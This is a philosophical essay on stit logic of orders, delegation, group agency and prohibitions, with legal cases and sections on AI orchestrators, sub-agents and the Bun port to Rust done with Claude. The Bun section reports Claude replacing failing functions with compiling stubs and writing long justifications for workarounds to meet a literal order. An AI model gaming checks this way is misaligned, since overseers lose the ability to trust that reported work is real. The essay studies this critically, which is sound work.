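The complement of the third order, "the report is written", doesn't specify a writer, so α has left that choice to β. Most people would say that β obeyed by getting γ to write it. In deliberative stit, though, β did not see to it that the report was written just by asking, because γ could have refused. β could still have guaranteed a report by planning to step in if γ failed. Or β might receive γ's draft at eleven and forward it to α, which guarantees that α has a report by noon, whoever wrote it. If that is what α wanted, β carried out the order by β's own choice.

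"Write the report" may order someone to write the report personally or only to see to it that the report gets written. Many English verbs of making allow both readings. "Caesar built a bridge over the Rhine" is true even though his soldiers did the work. "Eat the apple" and "Apologise to Henry", by contrast, require the person addressed to act personally. "Write" falls somewhere in between. A minister who writes to a constituent may only have signed the letter, but a student who hands in someone else's essay hasn't written an essay.

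This ambiguity comes from the verb, not the imperative, since "β wrote the report" has it too. Belnap and Perloff's paraphrase therefore doesn't remove it. "β sees to it that β writes the report" is exactly as ambiguous as "β writes the report". Adding "yourself" removes the ambiguity, but only by changing the complement.

Usually α's reason for choosing β determines whether β can obey the order through someone else. If α asked β because β was at the meeting, α wants β's own account of it. But if α asked because β runs the department, any competent writer there can do the writing.

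### Passing responsibility on

Norman and Reed built their logic of delegation to describe how an order gives someone responsibility, and it has a separate formula for each of these readings. Let W be the state in which the report is written, and w the action of writing it. With the agents' names changed to fit the example:

- Tβ wβ means that β is responsible for β's own writing of the report.
- Tβ w means that β is responsible for the writing of the report, whoever does it.
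- Sβ W means that β is responsible for the state in which the report is written.

The first order requires Tβ wβ and the third requires Sβ W, while "Write the report" could require either Tβ wβ or Tβ w. Norman and Reed say that β can satisfy Tβ w by ordering someone else to do the writing. Tβ w still requires somebody to write the report, whereas β might satisfy Sβ W by finding a suitable report in a drawer.

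Two of their basic principles are that nobody is responsible for a state that doesn't hold, and that responsibility for two states together is the same as responsibility for each:

Sβ A → A

Sβ(A ∧ B) ↔ Sβ A ∧ Sβ B

They also accept Chellas's principle that whoever acts through another is responsible for the result. It has one version for states and one for actions, with a standing for any action:

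QS: Sβ Sγ A → Sβ A

QT: Sβ Tγ a → Tβ a

Norman and Reed present QS as an axiom, but it follows from the other two principles and their rule that logically equivalent formulas are interchangeable. Since Sγ A implies A, Sγ A is equivalent to Sγ A ∧ A. So if β is responsible for Sγ A, β is also responsible for Sγ A ∧ A, and therefore for A. The same argument doesn't work for QT, because their language has no formula that joins a state to an action.

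This makes QS harder to assess on its own merits. Anyone who accepts it for this reason must also accept everything else the rule about conjunctions implies, including the kind of inference Belnap rejected in the case of the bandaged man.

Norman and Reed's worked example is also about a report. An employee, here β, has to submit it but lacks the resources, and has authority over γ. The transfer has six steps:

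1. β forms the intention to be responsible for the submission, Tβ w. (For this example, w is the action of submitting the report.)
2. β issues an order to γ with the content Tγ w.
3. Because β has authority, the order commits γ to β. γ now has to adopt a strategy for getting the report submitted.
4. γ submits the report. By default, whoever performs an action is responsible for it, though a court might make an exception for diminished responsibility. γ has now satisfied the order wholeheartedly, in Hamblin's sense of having a suitable strategy and keeping to it.
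5. A special rule of inference turns γ's wholehearted satisfaction of β's order into Sβ Tγ w: β is responsible for γ's being responsible.
6. By QT, β is responsible for the submission, as β intended.

If γ prefers to use a subordinate, the whole sequence repeats inside the fourth step, with γ in β's place.

The fifth step matters most because it connects γ's obedience to β's agency without requiring β to control γ's choice. It also gives β credit rather easily, since its rule does not require the order to have made a difference. Suppose γ had decided to submit the report before β said anything and would have done so anyway. γ still has a strategy and keeps to it, so the rule makes β responsible for γ's submission.

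The logic is also of little help to α if the report never arrives. By analogy with the first principle for states, β cannot be responsible for a submission that didn't happen, so Tβ w is false. α can still complain, because β had a duty to submit the report and the order to γ did not cancel it. "Transfer" is therefore slightly misleading, since β kept the duty after γ acquired one.

α may also want to stop β from passing the job on, perhaps because β is the best writer on the team. Norman and Reed do this by adding a guard to the content of the order:

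Tβ w ∧ (for every other agent z, ¬Sβ Tz w)

The guard forbids β to bring it about that anyone else is responsible for the writing. It is stated in terms of this result rather than an action called "delegating", because β can delegate by an order, a request or a hint. The guard is weaker than "Write the report yourself", which requires β to do the writing. It allows another agent to be responsible for the writing, so long as β did not bring that about.

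They also describe the opposite order, in which α tells β to find someone who can do the plastering properly. β disobeys this order by doing all the plastering alone.

### Orders to a group

α might instead have given the order to β and γ together. Belnap and Perloff distinguish two ways in which a group can see to something. In plain joint agency, the members' combined choices guarantee the result, and the result was not already settled. Strict joint agency adds that every member is essential: if we leave out any one member's choice, the remaining choices no longer guarantee the result.

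In the example with four histories, only β sends the report on h2. The pair still sees to it, in the plain sense, that the report is sent, because their combined choices leave open only h2. They don't strictly see to it, because β's choice was enough. The same is true on h1, where both send it. On h4, where neither sends it, they strictly see to it that the report is not sent, since either of them could have sent it.

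If α tells the pair to get the report out and doesn't care how, plain joint agency is enough for obedience. The order "Carry the piano upstairs together" requires strict joint agency. Strict joint agency is also better for giving credit afterwards, because under plain joint agency any idle bystander can be counted as part of the group that succeeded.

Norman and Reed have a similar problem with idle members. In their example, Alice and John's boss wants at least one of them to prepare a presentation. With P for "the presentation is ready", the obvious formula is

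SAlice P ∨ SJohn P

But if Alice doesn't prepare the presentation, this formula gives John no duty that he has failed to fulfil. They therefore prefer to make each of them responsible for the disjunction:

SAlice(SAlice P ∨ SJohn P) ∧ SJohn(SAlice P ∨ SJohn P)

Now John has to take account of what Alice is doing. But each disjunct implies P, so by the argument that proved QS, this formula implies both SAlice P and SJohn P. Whenever the order is satisfied in this form, John is responsible for the presentation even if Alice made every slide. That is reasonable if John made sure she was doing it, but we still can't tell who did the work.

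Their general definition lets α set a minimum number. If at least two of three people must attend a meeting, each of the three is responsible for seeing to it that some team of two or more is responsible for attending. Suppose the first and third agree to go, and then the third falls ill. The only remaining team is the first and second, so the second now has to go, even though nobody has issued a new order.

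These distinctions also matter for orders to one person. Suppose the report needs β's figures and γ's text, and neither can supply the other's part. If both do their part, the pair strictly sees to it that the report is written, but β alone does not. If α gave the order only to β, α asked β to guarantee something that no single person could. A more charitable reading is that α asked β to supply the figures and get γ's help.

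### Acting through others in law

Courts have decided similar questions, so their rulings are a useful test of these formulas. The maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which Chellas had in mind for Q, is part of the law of agency. If β authorises γ to sign a contract on β's behalf and γ signs it, the contract binds β.

English courts sometimes go further than Q. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a requisitioned factory complained that an official had made a decision that was the minister's to make. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision was the minister's. In Norman and Reed's terms, QT would make the minister responsible for a decision that someone else took, whereas the court treated the minister as having taken it. But some deeds, such as sitting an examination or serving a prison sentence, can't be done through an agent.

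A second maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, forbids people to pass on a power that someone else has delegated to them. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board had the power to suspend dockers and left the port manager to use it. The Court of Appeal held that the suspension was void, so although the manager had done what the board wanted, nobody had suspended the dockers in law.

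This bar is like Norman and Reed's guard, except that it applies by default. Courts relax it when the person who gave the power agreed, expressly or implicitly, to further delegation, and they are less strict about routine tasks that need no special judgement. "Write the report" can sensibly be read the same way. β may have a typist prepare the pages, but if α relied on β's judgement, β may not leave the conclusions to γ.

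Under the third rule, confusingly called a "non-delegable duty", a person can usually give the work to somebody else but remains liable if that person does it carelessly. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a pupil who suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority had a duty of this kind, so it would be liable if those running the lesson had been careless, even if it had chosen the contractor carefully.

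A duty like this fits McNamara's analysis better than Belnap and Perloff's. The council is obligated to be such that someone takes reasonable care during the lesson, and it can fail because of someone else's choice that it could not have controlled. The stit view can describe the council's choice of contractor, but that choice may have been faultless.

The law also puts limits on responsibility for other people's actions. Norman and Reed imagine a consultant who releases a psychiatric patient, who then goes home and murders his family. They compare two principles about the future, where F means "at some point in a possible future":

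Sβ F Sγ A → Sβ F A

Sβ F Sγ A → F Sβ A

If the release made γ's murders possible, the first principle makes the consultant responsible for the possibility that the family dies. Depending on what the consultant knew, that might support a charge of negligence. The second principle implies that the consultant may become responsible for the deaths themselves, which might support a charge of murder or manslaughter. Norman and Reed reject the second principle for many social systems and argue that legal systems don't generally accept it.

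These cases show that whether β obeyed is a separate question from whether β is liable for the result. β may obey by using γ and still be liable for γ's mistakes, or may disobey by using γ even if γ makes no mistakes.

### When the addressee is an AI model

A large language model working as an agent can write the report itself, or it can split the job among sub-agents, which are often copies of the same model. The model that assigns the work is called the orchestrator. If α gives an order to an orchestrator, the orchestrator is in β's position and each sub-agent is in γ's.

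Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing a task into parts, and that someone has to be accountable for the outcome. They propose that whoever assigns a task should state how much autonomy goes with it. In "atomic execution" the agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task. In "open-ended delegation" it may divide up the objective and pursue sub-goals, and α can even delegate the choice of whom to delegate to. If α had to state the degree of autonomy in advance, β would not have to guess whether "Write the report" allows help from γ.

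Their rule for permissions is a compromise between free delegation and the legal bar on it. An agent that delegates part of a task may pass on only the permissions needed for that part. For example, a sub-agent that writes the section on sales might be allowed to read the sales figures, but not to change them or open the payroll. The delegating agent may also need separate permission to grant permissions, because an agent that is competent at a task may still be a poor judge of who else can do it.

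Two other proposals have similar aims. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a term of a contract and limits the resources available to agents in a chain of delegation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates delegation from ownership. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 during a fixed period. The agent's right to trade ends with the period, or earlier if she revokes it, but Alice is accountable because she owns the agent. Her position is much like that of someone with a non-delegable duty.

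Long chains are also hard to supervise. If α delegates to β and β delegates to γ, α may have no contract with γ and no way to watch γ work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that β should monitor γ and send α a signed report on γ's performance, while α checks how well β monitors. They also worry about the "zone of indifference", organisation theorists' term for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain, agents can pass along a small misunderstanding if it falls inside each one's zone. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when an instruction is technically permitted but ambiguous enough to justify asking the delegator or a human about it.

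Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, the agent should keep dividing the task until each part can be verified. Checking the outcome suits "See to it that the report is written" much better than "Write the report yourself", because α usually can't tell from a finished report who wrote it. To check whether the second order was obeyed, α would need what they call process-level monitoring, which follows the work as it happens.

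OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires models to follow a clearly defined chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, this chain includes the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If we extend the chain to sub-agents, an orchestrator's authority over them has to come from the people who gave it the task, so it could not authorise a sub-agent to do anything those people could not have authorised.

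OpenAI also explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. In the terms used here, α's purpose in giving an order is not automatically part of the order's complement. This matters more when an order passes through several agents, since each might replace the order with its own idea of what α was trying to achieve.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), a comparable document from Anthropic, describes the values and behaviour the company intends its model, Claude, to have, and plays a crucial role in Claude's training. When one Claude directs others, the orchestrator and the sub-agents may therefore have much the same values. That should help the sub-agents understand what the orchestrator wants, but it makes them a weaker check on the orchestrator than a human subordinate with different scruples would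 be.

### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, decided to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust to prevent a common class of memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent. Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already shipping the port, but it doesn't test his account of how the port was made.

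Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that assigned tasks to Claudes and collected the results. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 Claudes each. Typically, one Claude wrote or fixed some code, at least two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same piece of memory twice.

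Before the main run, Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other Claudes. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the workflows' output and, when something went wrong, had Claude change the loop instead of correcting the code by hand.

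One failure came from an order to get all the "crates", Rust's units of code, to compile. Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile without doing the function's job. Stubs can satisfy the literal order, but Sumner obviously wanted the crates to work as well. Claude had also begun writing long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. He reports that these problems stopped within a few hours.

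When every test passed on every platform, Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the port into Bun's main codebase. The change added just over a million lines. It also introduced 19 known regressions, where something that used to work no longer did, and the team later fixed them all.

Sumner writes, "I rewrote Bun in Rust using about 50 dynamic workflows", and later that Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at peak. Both statements sound natural and they don't contradict each other, so "write" can describe both directing the work and producing the code.

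### Agents or tools

Stit logic takes the list of agents as given, so it can describe the Bun port with or without the Claudes on that list.

Suppose first that each Claude is an agent with choices. A Claude that puts a line of code in a file could have written something else, so it sees to it that the file contains that line. Sumner does not see to it that the Claude writes the line, because no choice of his can guarantee another agent's choice. He can see to it that the Claudes receive a guide and that reviewers get every change. He can also take options away. When some of Bun's tests threatened to use up the machine's resources, he found that they needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and imposed limits on memory and processing power. (The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times anyway.)

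Now suppose that the Claudes are tools, so that Sumner is the only agent. If they were as dependable as a compiler, he would have seen to everything they produced, because his command would have guaranteed the output. But he could not predict what Claude would write, and at first he didn't expect the port to work. His choice to start a workflow left open some histories with good code and others with stubs. The stubs were then nobody's doing, just as it is nobody's doing if a mail server fails after β has pressed "send".

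| What came about | Who saw to it if the Claudes are agents | Who saw to it if they are unpredictable tools |
|---|---|---|
| A file contains a particular line of Rust | the Claude that put it there | nobody |
| Some functions are stubs | the Claudes that replaced them | nobody |
| The port passes the tests | Sumner and the Claudes together | nobody, strictly speaking |
| The port is Bun's main codebase | Sumner | Sumner |

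The third row leaves out crashes and other accidents. If the Claudes are agents, the joint agency in that row is plain and probably not strict. Another Claude could have taken over a file if one had failed, and two reviewers may find the same mistake, so few individual Claudes were essential. If they are tools, the row's verdict that Sumner did not see to the port is hard to believe, because he planned it, supervised it and kept going until it passed. The requirement of a guarantee is too strict for anyone who works with unreliable equipment. On this reading, describing his achievement requires one of the weaker "brings it about" operators.

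The last row is the same in both columns because merging the port was Sumner's own choice and he could have declined. Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that verification turns a provisional result into a settled one. But whoever makes such a final choice also becomes an agent of the mistakes in the result. One of the regressions came from a line that updated Bun's record of changed files. The line was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so Bun stopped updating the record in those releases. Once the line was in the port, merging the port guaranteed that it would be in Bun, so in Belnap's sense Sumner unknowingly saw to it that the line was there.

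It is less clear which column is right. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish agents from simple subroutines and from specialist models "without any notable agency", but they don't offer a test for agency. Sumner often writes as if the Claudes were agents. For example, he says he separated writers from reviewers because the Claude that wrote the code wants it to be accepted. Anthropic also lists several Claude models among the contributors to Claude's constitution. But Sumner dealt with failures by having the process changed, which is how one treats a machine. A good manager would do the same with a badly organised team, so this is weak evidence either way.

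The Claudes may have been separate agents even though they were copies of one model. Independence requires every combination of their simultaneous choices to be possible, but the combinations needn't be equally likely, so sixty-four copies prone to the same mistake may still satisfy it.

Whether the Claudes are agents or tools matters for some orders but not others. If an employer had told Sumner, "See to it that Bun is rewritten in Rust," he would have obeyed either way, provided that seeing to it doesn't require a guarantee. If the employer had told him to rewrite it himself, he would have disobeyed if the Claudes are agents, but he might have obeyed if they are tools, since using a tool does not normally stop someone from doing a job personally. A contract that forbids subcontracting raises the same problem.

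If the addressee is a model, "yourself" becomes ambiguous too. An orchestrator that gives the report to a copy of itself keeps the work within the same model, but the copy has its own instructions and may not have access to what α said. A copy is enough if α only wants a particular model's standard of writing, but if α wants one continuous train of thought behind the report, α should explicitly forbid sub-agents.

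## Which means an order leaves open

A ban on subcontracting excludes one way of doing a job and leaves the others open. Most orders exclude even less. "See to it that the report is sent" specifies only a result, and β may reach it by a method that α never thought of and would have forbidden. We need to know what else β sees to while carrying out such an order to say what it permits.

### Seeing to the consequences

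A stit operator is closed under consequence if, whenever β sees to it that A and A implies B, β also sees to it that B. Chellas stit has this property, but deliberative and achievement stit do not. Belnap defends the lack of closure with the case of the bandaged man, and Chellas replies that the case rests on a confusion about the scope of "an injured man".

Let F stand for "is an injured man", G for "is bandaged" and ∃x for "there is some x such that". "β sees to it that an injured man is bandaged" then has a narrow and a wide reading:

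[β stit: ∃x(Fx ∧ Gx)]

∃x(Fx ∧ [β stit: Gx])

With closure, only the narrow reading implies that β sees to it that there is an injured man. Chellas prefers the wide reading and adds that nobody would be tempted by the narrow one if the sentence were about "the injured man".

Orders have the same two readings. Suppose that, on a morning without patients, an instructor tells a trainee to see to it that an injured man is bandaged. On the narrow reading, the trainee could carry out the order by injuring a passer-by and bandaging him. The trainee would then also have seen to it that there was an injured man, on both Belnap's and Chellas's definitions, because it was not already settled that there would be one.

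So Belnap and Chellas disagree about less than it seems. With deliberative stit, whenever A implies B,

[β dstit: A] → ([β dstit: B] ∨ □B)

If β's choice guarantees A, it also guarantees any consequence B of A. If B is not already settled, then B is false on some history through the moment, which is all that the negative condition requires. So β sees to every consequence of A except those that were already settled. For example, Belnap's injured man was hurt before β arrived, so β does not see to it that he is injured.

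Belnap could not accept the remaining cases without giving up the negative condition. Every statement implies the logical truths, such as 0 = 0, and on his view nobody sees to a logical truth, because it could not have been false. If closure held without exception, anyone who saw to anything would also see to it that 0 = 0, so on Belnap's view nobody would see to anything. Chellas accepts that people do see to it that 0 = 0, as "a sort of trivial pursuit" that comes with seeing to anything.

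Achievement stit adds a complication about timing, which Belnap credits to Gupta. β can see to it that A, and see to it that if A then B, without seeing to it that B. Belnap gives only a diagram, but an office example shows how this can happen. At eight, β sets up the mail system so that the report cannot go out unless the auditor has approved it. At nine the auditor approves it, and at ten β sends it. β has seen to it that the report was sent, and that if it was sent, it was approved. But β has not seen to it that the report was approved. That was the auditor's doing, since at eight the auditor could still have refused, and by ten the approval was settled.

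The case depends on the order of the two choices. If β's choice guaranteeing the conditional had come at the same time as or after the choice guaranteeing A, β would have seen to it that B.

### Orders for two things

Karpov illustrates his result about orders to do two things with a parent who tells a child to go to the hospital and visit her grandmother. According to Karpov, the child has not received the order "Go to the hospital", so she cannot treat that part as an order on its own.

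His proof depends on α's agency rather than β's. In his formula, α has seen to it that β ought to do something, and this "seen to it" has its own negative condition. Suppose the child's mother told her in the morning to go to the hospital to get a plaster cast removed. In the afternoon her father says, "Go to the hospital and visit your grandmother." He has seen to it that she ought to do both, because without him she would not have had to make the visit, but he has not seen to it that she ought to go to the hospital, because she had to go anyway.

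That is a fair observation about where the obligation came from, but the child still ought to do each thing, because she ought to do both. If nobody had mentioned the hospital before, Karpov's own formula would imply that her father had ordered each thing separately. So his example needs the mother's order, or something like it, to show what he wants.

(Karpov also considers an order with a single complement, "you go to the hospital and visit your grandmother". He derives his result for this order from the result for two separate complements. The derivation assumes that α sees to whatever follows from what α sees to, which is the principle in dispute. The plaster cast gives the result directly.)

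A better objection to detaching half of an order may be that it could lead to a pointless journey. Suppose the father's order is the only one, and at three o'clock the ward cancels all visits. A child who had deduced a free-standing order to go to the hospital would still go. But the deduction only concerned what she ought to do when her father spoke. No history through the moment of cancellation contains the visit, so the standards in force then have to pick out new ideal histories, and the earlier deduction doesn't imply that these include the journey.

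Timing also matters for conditional orders. Suppose α orders β to sign the report if it is typed, and also orders β to see to it that it is typed. Karpov proves that α has then ordered β to sign it, but his proof assumes that α gives both orders at the same moment. If α gives them at different times, Gupta's problem returns. Suppose α gives the conditional order at eight, γ independently requires β's signature at nine, and α orders the typing at ten. Then β ought to sign, but γ, not α, saw to it that β ought to.

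### Post it or burn it

"The letter is posted" implies "the letter is posted or burnt". If orders followed the logic of their complements, "Post the letter" would imply "Post the letter or burn it". Almost nobody accepts that inference, known as Ross's paradox after Alf Ross. Perloff's result that seeing to A does not imply seeing to A or B seems to block the inference.

It does so only in unusual cases. Suppose β can post the letter, burn it or leave it in a drawer. If β posts it, β guarantees that it is posted, and therefore that it is posted or burnt. β could instead have left it in the drawer, and then it would have been neither. Both conditions hold, so β sees to it that the letter is posted or burnt.

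The inference fails only if there is no such third possibility. Suppose a fire is spreading through the building, and the letter will burn unless β takes it to the postbox. It is now settled that the letter will be posted or burnt. By posting it, β sees to it that it is posted, but not that it is posted or burnt. (With achievement stit, even this case has an exception. If β started the fire at eight and nobody could stop it, β's choice at eight guaranteed that the letter would be posted or burnt, so β did see to that.)

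Karpov applies the argument to α's act of ordering. He proves that an order to post the letter need not involve an order to post or burn it. He also claims that it never does, but his proof doesn't show this. In his countermodel, β already ought to post or burn the letter whatever α does, as might happen if office rules require staff to send or destroy every letter by the end of the day. Without such a rule, when α says "Post it", α does see to it that β ought to post or burn the letter.

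Stit logic therefore doesn't solve Ross's paradox, because the unwelcome conclusion still follows in exactly the cases that made people uneasy. It doesn't follow when a building is on fire or an office has an odd rule.

One response accepts the conclusion and explains why it sounds wrong. If β ought to post the letter, then β ought to do something that amounts to posting or burning it. That is true but unhelpful, because β would still disobey the order by burning the letter. As with the hospital visit, the conclusion does not give β an alternative if the postbox turns out to be sealed.

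"Post it or burn it" sounds wrong as a conclusion because, as an order, it would also tell β that either will do. α gave no such permission by saying "Post it", and a logic of what β sees to cannot represent the permission. In *Imperatives Denote Actions*, Barker therefore treats Ross's paradox together with the puzzle of free choice permission, which is why "You may post it or burn it" seems to permit each, and uses the two as the main test of his proposal that imperatives denote actions. Kit Fine's account of compliance also avoids the inference. Burning the letter complies with "Post it or burn it" but is not part of any action that complies with "Post it", so "Post it" does not contain "Post it or burn it".

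These approaches explain what α has permitted. Closure up to settled facts is more useful for working out what β has done, because it makes β the agent of effects that α never mentioned in the order.

### Three ways of getting the report sent

At nine, α tells β to see to it that the report is sent by noon. The report is in β's outbox, but β's account is locked. β can fill in an automatic form, which unlocks the account and releases the report. β can also log in to γ's account without permission and send a copy from there. Or β can ask γ to send it. Suppose that the form and the login always work, and that after choosing, β has no further choice before noon.

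| β's choice | Report certain to go by noon? | [β dstit: sent] | What else β sees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| use the form | yes | true | the help desk has a record of the lock |
| use γ's account | yes | true | a message goes out under γ's name without γ's permission |
| ask γ | no | false | γ has a request to consider |
| wait | no | false | nothing about the report |

As before, the stit order excludes waiting, luck and reliance on γ's free choice. But the formula sets no further condition on a choice that guarantees the result, so the form and the unauthorised login satisfy the order equally well.

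Most managers would be happy with the form, accept the request to γ, and object to the login, whereas the formula allows the login and rules out the request.

The same would be true of a worse method. If shutting down everyone else's email were the only way β could guarantee that the report went out, doing so would make [β dstit: sent] true. The state-of-affairs view is no stricter about harm, and it also lets β wait and hope that the report gets sent. An order for a particular type of action can exclude the login, but then α has to specify the method.

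In stit logic, the harm is at least β's doing. By logging in, β guarantees that a message goes out under γ's name without permission. Nothing had settled that beforehand, so β sees to it, whether or not β cares about it, although the order places no condition on it.

Risks are harder to capture. While β types γ's password, someone may read it over β's shoulder. Even if someone does, β hasn't seen to it that the password is read, because β's choice left open that nobody would look. If nobody does, there is no harm for β to have seen to. An agent can run many such risks without seeing to any of the resulting harms.

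α could build a limit into the complement: β is to see to it that the report is sent and that γ's account is not used. This works for every method that α thinks of. For the others, α has to rely on rules that apply to β anyway.

Suppose the company forbids staff to use one another's accounts. The ideal histories must then conform to both the order and the rule. β fills in the form on all of them, since that is the only choice that guarantees the report without breaking the rule. The order and the rule together require β to use the form, although neither mentions it.

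If the form is out of service, no history conforms to both the order and the rule. By definition there must be at least one ideal history, so either the order or the rule must be set aside, and the logic does not determine which. Most people would expect β to follow the rule and tell α that the report will be late.

### Three kinds of prohibition

Now suppose α wants to protect an archive of old reports. Let R be "the archive is deleted". α can forbid β to see to it that R, order β to refrain from seeing to it, or order β to see to it that R does not happen:

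- **Bare ban:** ¬[β stit: R]
- **Order to refrain:** [β stit: ¬[β stit: R]]
- **Order to prevent:** [β stit: ¬R]

Forbidding something differs from ordering someone to refrain from it, because you can refrain only from what you have an opportunity to do. To adapt an example of Belnap's, you would comply with a ban on arranging the moon, but you could not carry out an order to refrain from arranging it.

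Belnap can accept bare bans without giving up the restricted complement thesis, since he lists prohibition as a separate construction with an agentive complement: α forbids "β sees to it that R". This account also correctly implies that the clerk who never finds the forbidden safe complies with the ban without having refrained from anything.

The table applies the three forms to the archive, using deliberative stit. Unless β locks the archive, γ is able to delete it.

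| What happens | Bare ban | Order to refrain | Order to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| β deletes the archive | broken | disobeyed | disobeyed |
| β could delete it but leaves it alone, and so does γ | kept | carried out | not carried out |
| β could delete it but leaves it alone, and γ deletes it | kept | carried out | not carried out |
| β has no access to it | kept | not carried out | not carried out |
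| β could delete it but locks it against everyone | kept | carried out | carried out |

Anyone who carries out the order to refrain or the order to prevent also complies with the bare ban, but neither order implies the other. If β leaves the archive alone, β refrains from deleting it but does not prevent γ from deleting it. If β has the right to lock the archive but not to delete it, locking it prevents the deletion but is not refraining, because β never had the option of seeing to the deletion.

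Another advantage of a bare ban is that β can always obey it. If every choice open to β guaranteed R, R would be settled, and β would not be seeing to it. So at any moment, β has at least one choice that β can make without seeing to it that R.

This does not extend to several bans at once. Suppose there are two archives, and each of β's choices guarantees the loss of one or the other. β can obey either ban but not both. Another choice that guarantees neither loss, such as declining the job, would remove the conflict.

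An order to prevent something gives no such assurance. If γ can delete the archive whatever β does, no choice of β's will carry out the order. Even when β can carry it out, the order leaves the means open, just as "See to it that the report is sent" does, because it is an order for a result. β might protect the archive by cancelling every colleague's access to the company's files.

### Getting someone else to do it

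Suppose α has imposed the bare ban. At nine β asks γ to delete the archive, and at ten γ deletes it. β's request did not guarantee the deletion, because γ could have refused. So β has not seen to it that the archive was deleted, and has obeyed the ban. If β could have deleted it at nine and had no later chance to, β has even refrained in the technical sense.

This is why β's asking γ to send the report did not count as obeying the order. As in the chain of command, β cannot see to it that γ acts, so under principle Q, responsibility for γ's act does not pass back to β.

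A demanding test of agency therefore makes orders hard to obey and bans easy to keep. If α denies that β saw to it that the report was sent, α cannot consistently say, by the same test, that β saw to it that the archive was deleted.

Giving up independence does not help, because β's request comes before γ's act. The order to prevent closes the gap: because the archive is deleted, β has not carried it out. But it does not distinguish between a β who asked γ to delete the archive and one who knew nothing about the deletion. It is too strong for most colleagues, although it may suit someone whose job is to guard the archive.

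A more modest repair is to forbid the request. Although β cannot guarantee that γ will delete the archive, β can guarantee that γ receives a message asking γ to delete it. "γ receives such a message" can therefore serve as the complement of a bare ban, and α can check whether β has obeyed the ban. But β can also try to get γ to delete the archive by dropping a hint, offering money, or leaving the archive selected on γ's screen, so α needs a separate ban for each method.

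If β has authority over γ, α could forbid β to place γ under an obligation:

[β astit: O[γ dstit: R]]

This covers every order β might give, however β words it. Bribes and requests between equals fall outside it.

Lorini and Sartor's notion of influence covers these too, provided they make deletion γ's only rational choice. Influence in this sense does not require γ to act, which is useful in a ban because α presumably wants to forbid the attempt whether or not it works. The ban still doesn't cover cases where γ deletes the archive against γ's own preferences, perhaps because β charmed γ into it.

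The remaining repair replaces the operator. If α forbids β to ensure R "directly or through others", the deletion can count as β's doing under an indirect operator of the "brings it about" kind, and a suitable version of principle Q extends the ban along a whole chain of intermediaries. Norman and Reed's guard against delegation can be adapted to the same end by forbidding β to be responsible for any other agent's being responsible for the deletion. This closes the gap without making β answer for what γ does unprompted, though α still needs an account of when β's conduct counts as ensuring γ's.

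α does not have to use the same operator for orders and bans. "Write the report yourself, and don't let anyone see the draft through any doing of yours" combines a strict condition on the writing with a loose one on disclosure. There is nothing inconsistent in that. A cautious α will often want β to do the work in person and to answer for harm done through others.

The repairs that concern γ's choice do not deal with chance. If β runs a faulty program that wipes the archive nine times in ten, β has not seen to the deletion even when it happens. Belnap and Perloff consider a version of stit in which an agent guarantees only a high probability, and α could use it to forbid β to make the deletion probable. This order would cover the faulty program and many requests to γ, but α would have to specify what probability is too high.

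### What developers forbid their models to do

Companies that train AI models face the same choices when they write general rules for a model's conduct. In introducing Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes "hard constraints", which forbid some especially high-stakes behaviours outright. The company says that such rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but that they can work badly in unforeseen situations or when followed too rigidly. It relies mainly on the model's judgement instead.

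"Behaviours in which Claude should never engage" limits the model's own actions. In stit terms it is a bare ban, which only requires the model to avoid doing the thing itself. A standing order to prevent some catastrophe would instead give the model a goal to pursue by whatever means guaranteed it, including drastic ones. If declining a request is always possible and never guarantees a forbidden outcome, the model can also obey any number of bare bans at once.

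Whether a bare ban of this kind covers help given to others depends on how the developer describes the behaviour. A ban on building a biological weapon does not apply to a model that explains to someone else how to build one, but a ban on *giving substantial help* to people who want to build one does, because giving the help is the model's own act, whatever those people then do. This closes the gap in the same way as forbidding β's request to γ, but with a broader description of the forbidden act.

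For less extreme harms, the constitution explicitly treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that a model facilitates and that occur through a third party's free actions. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks in. The distinction in stit logic also depends on the other person's free choice. But the constitution says that both locksmiths may have acted wrongly in some sense, and that Claude should not facilitate people who seek to do harmful things.

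In most such cases, the constitution has the model weigh harms against benefits. The factors include how probable the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, whether the model would be its proximate cause, and whether it would have happened without the model, as it might if the information is freely available. Of these, a bare ban in stit logic captures only proximate cause, and only roughly. Because the constitution includes probability, it also covers the risks that stit misses, but its rule is harder to apply and to check.

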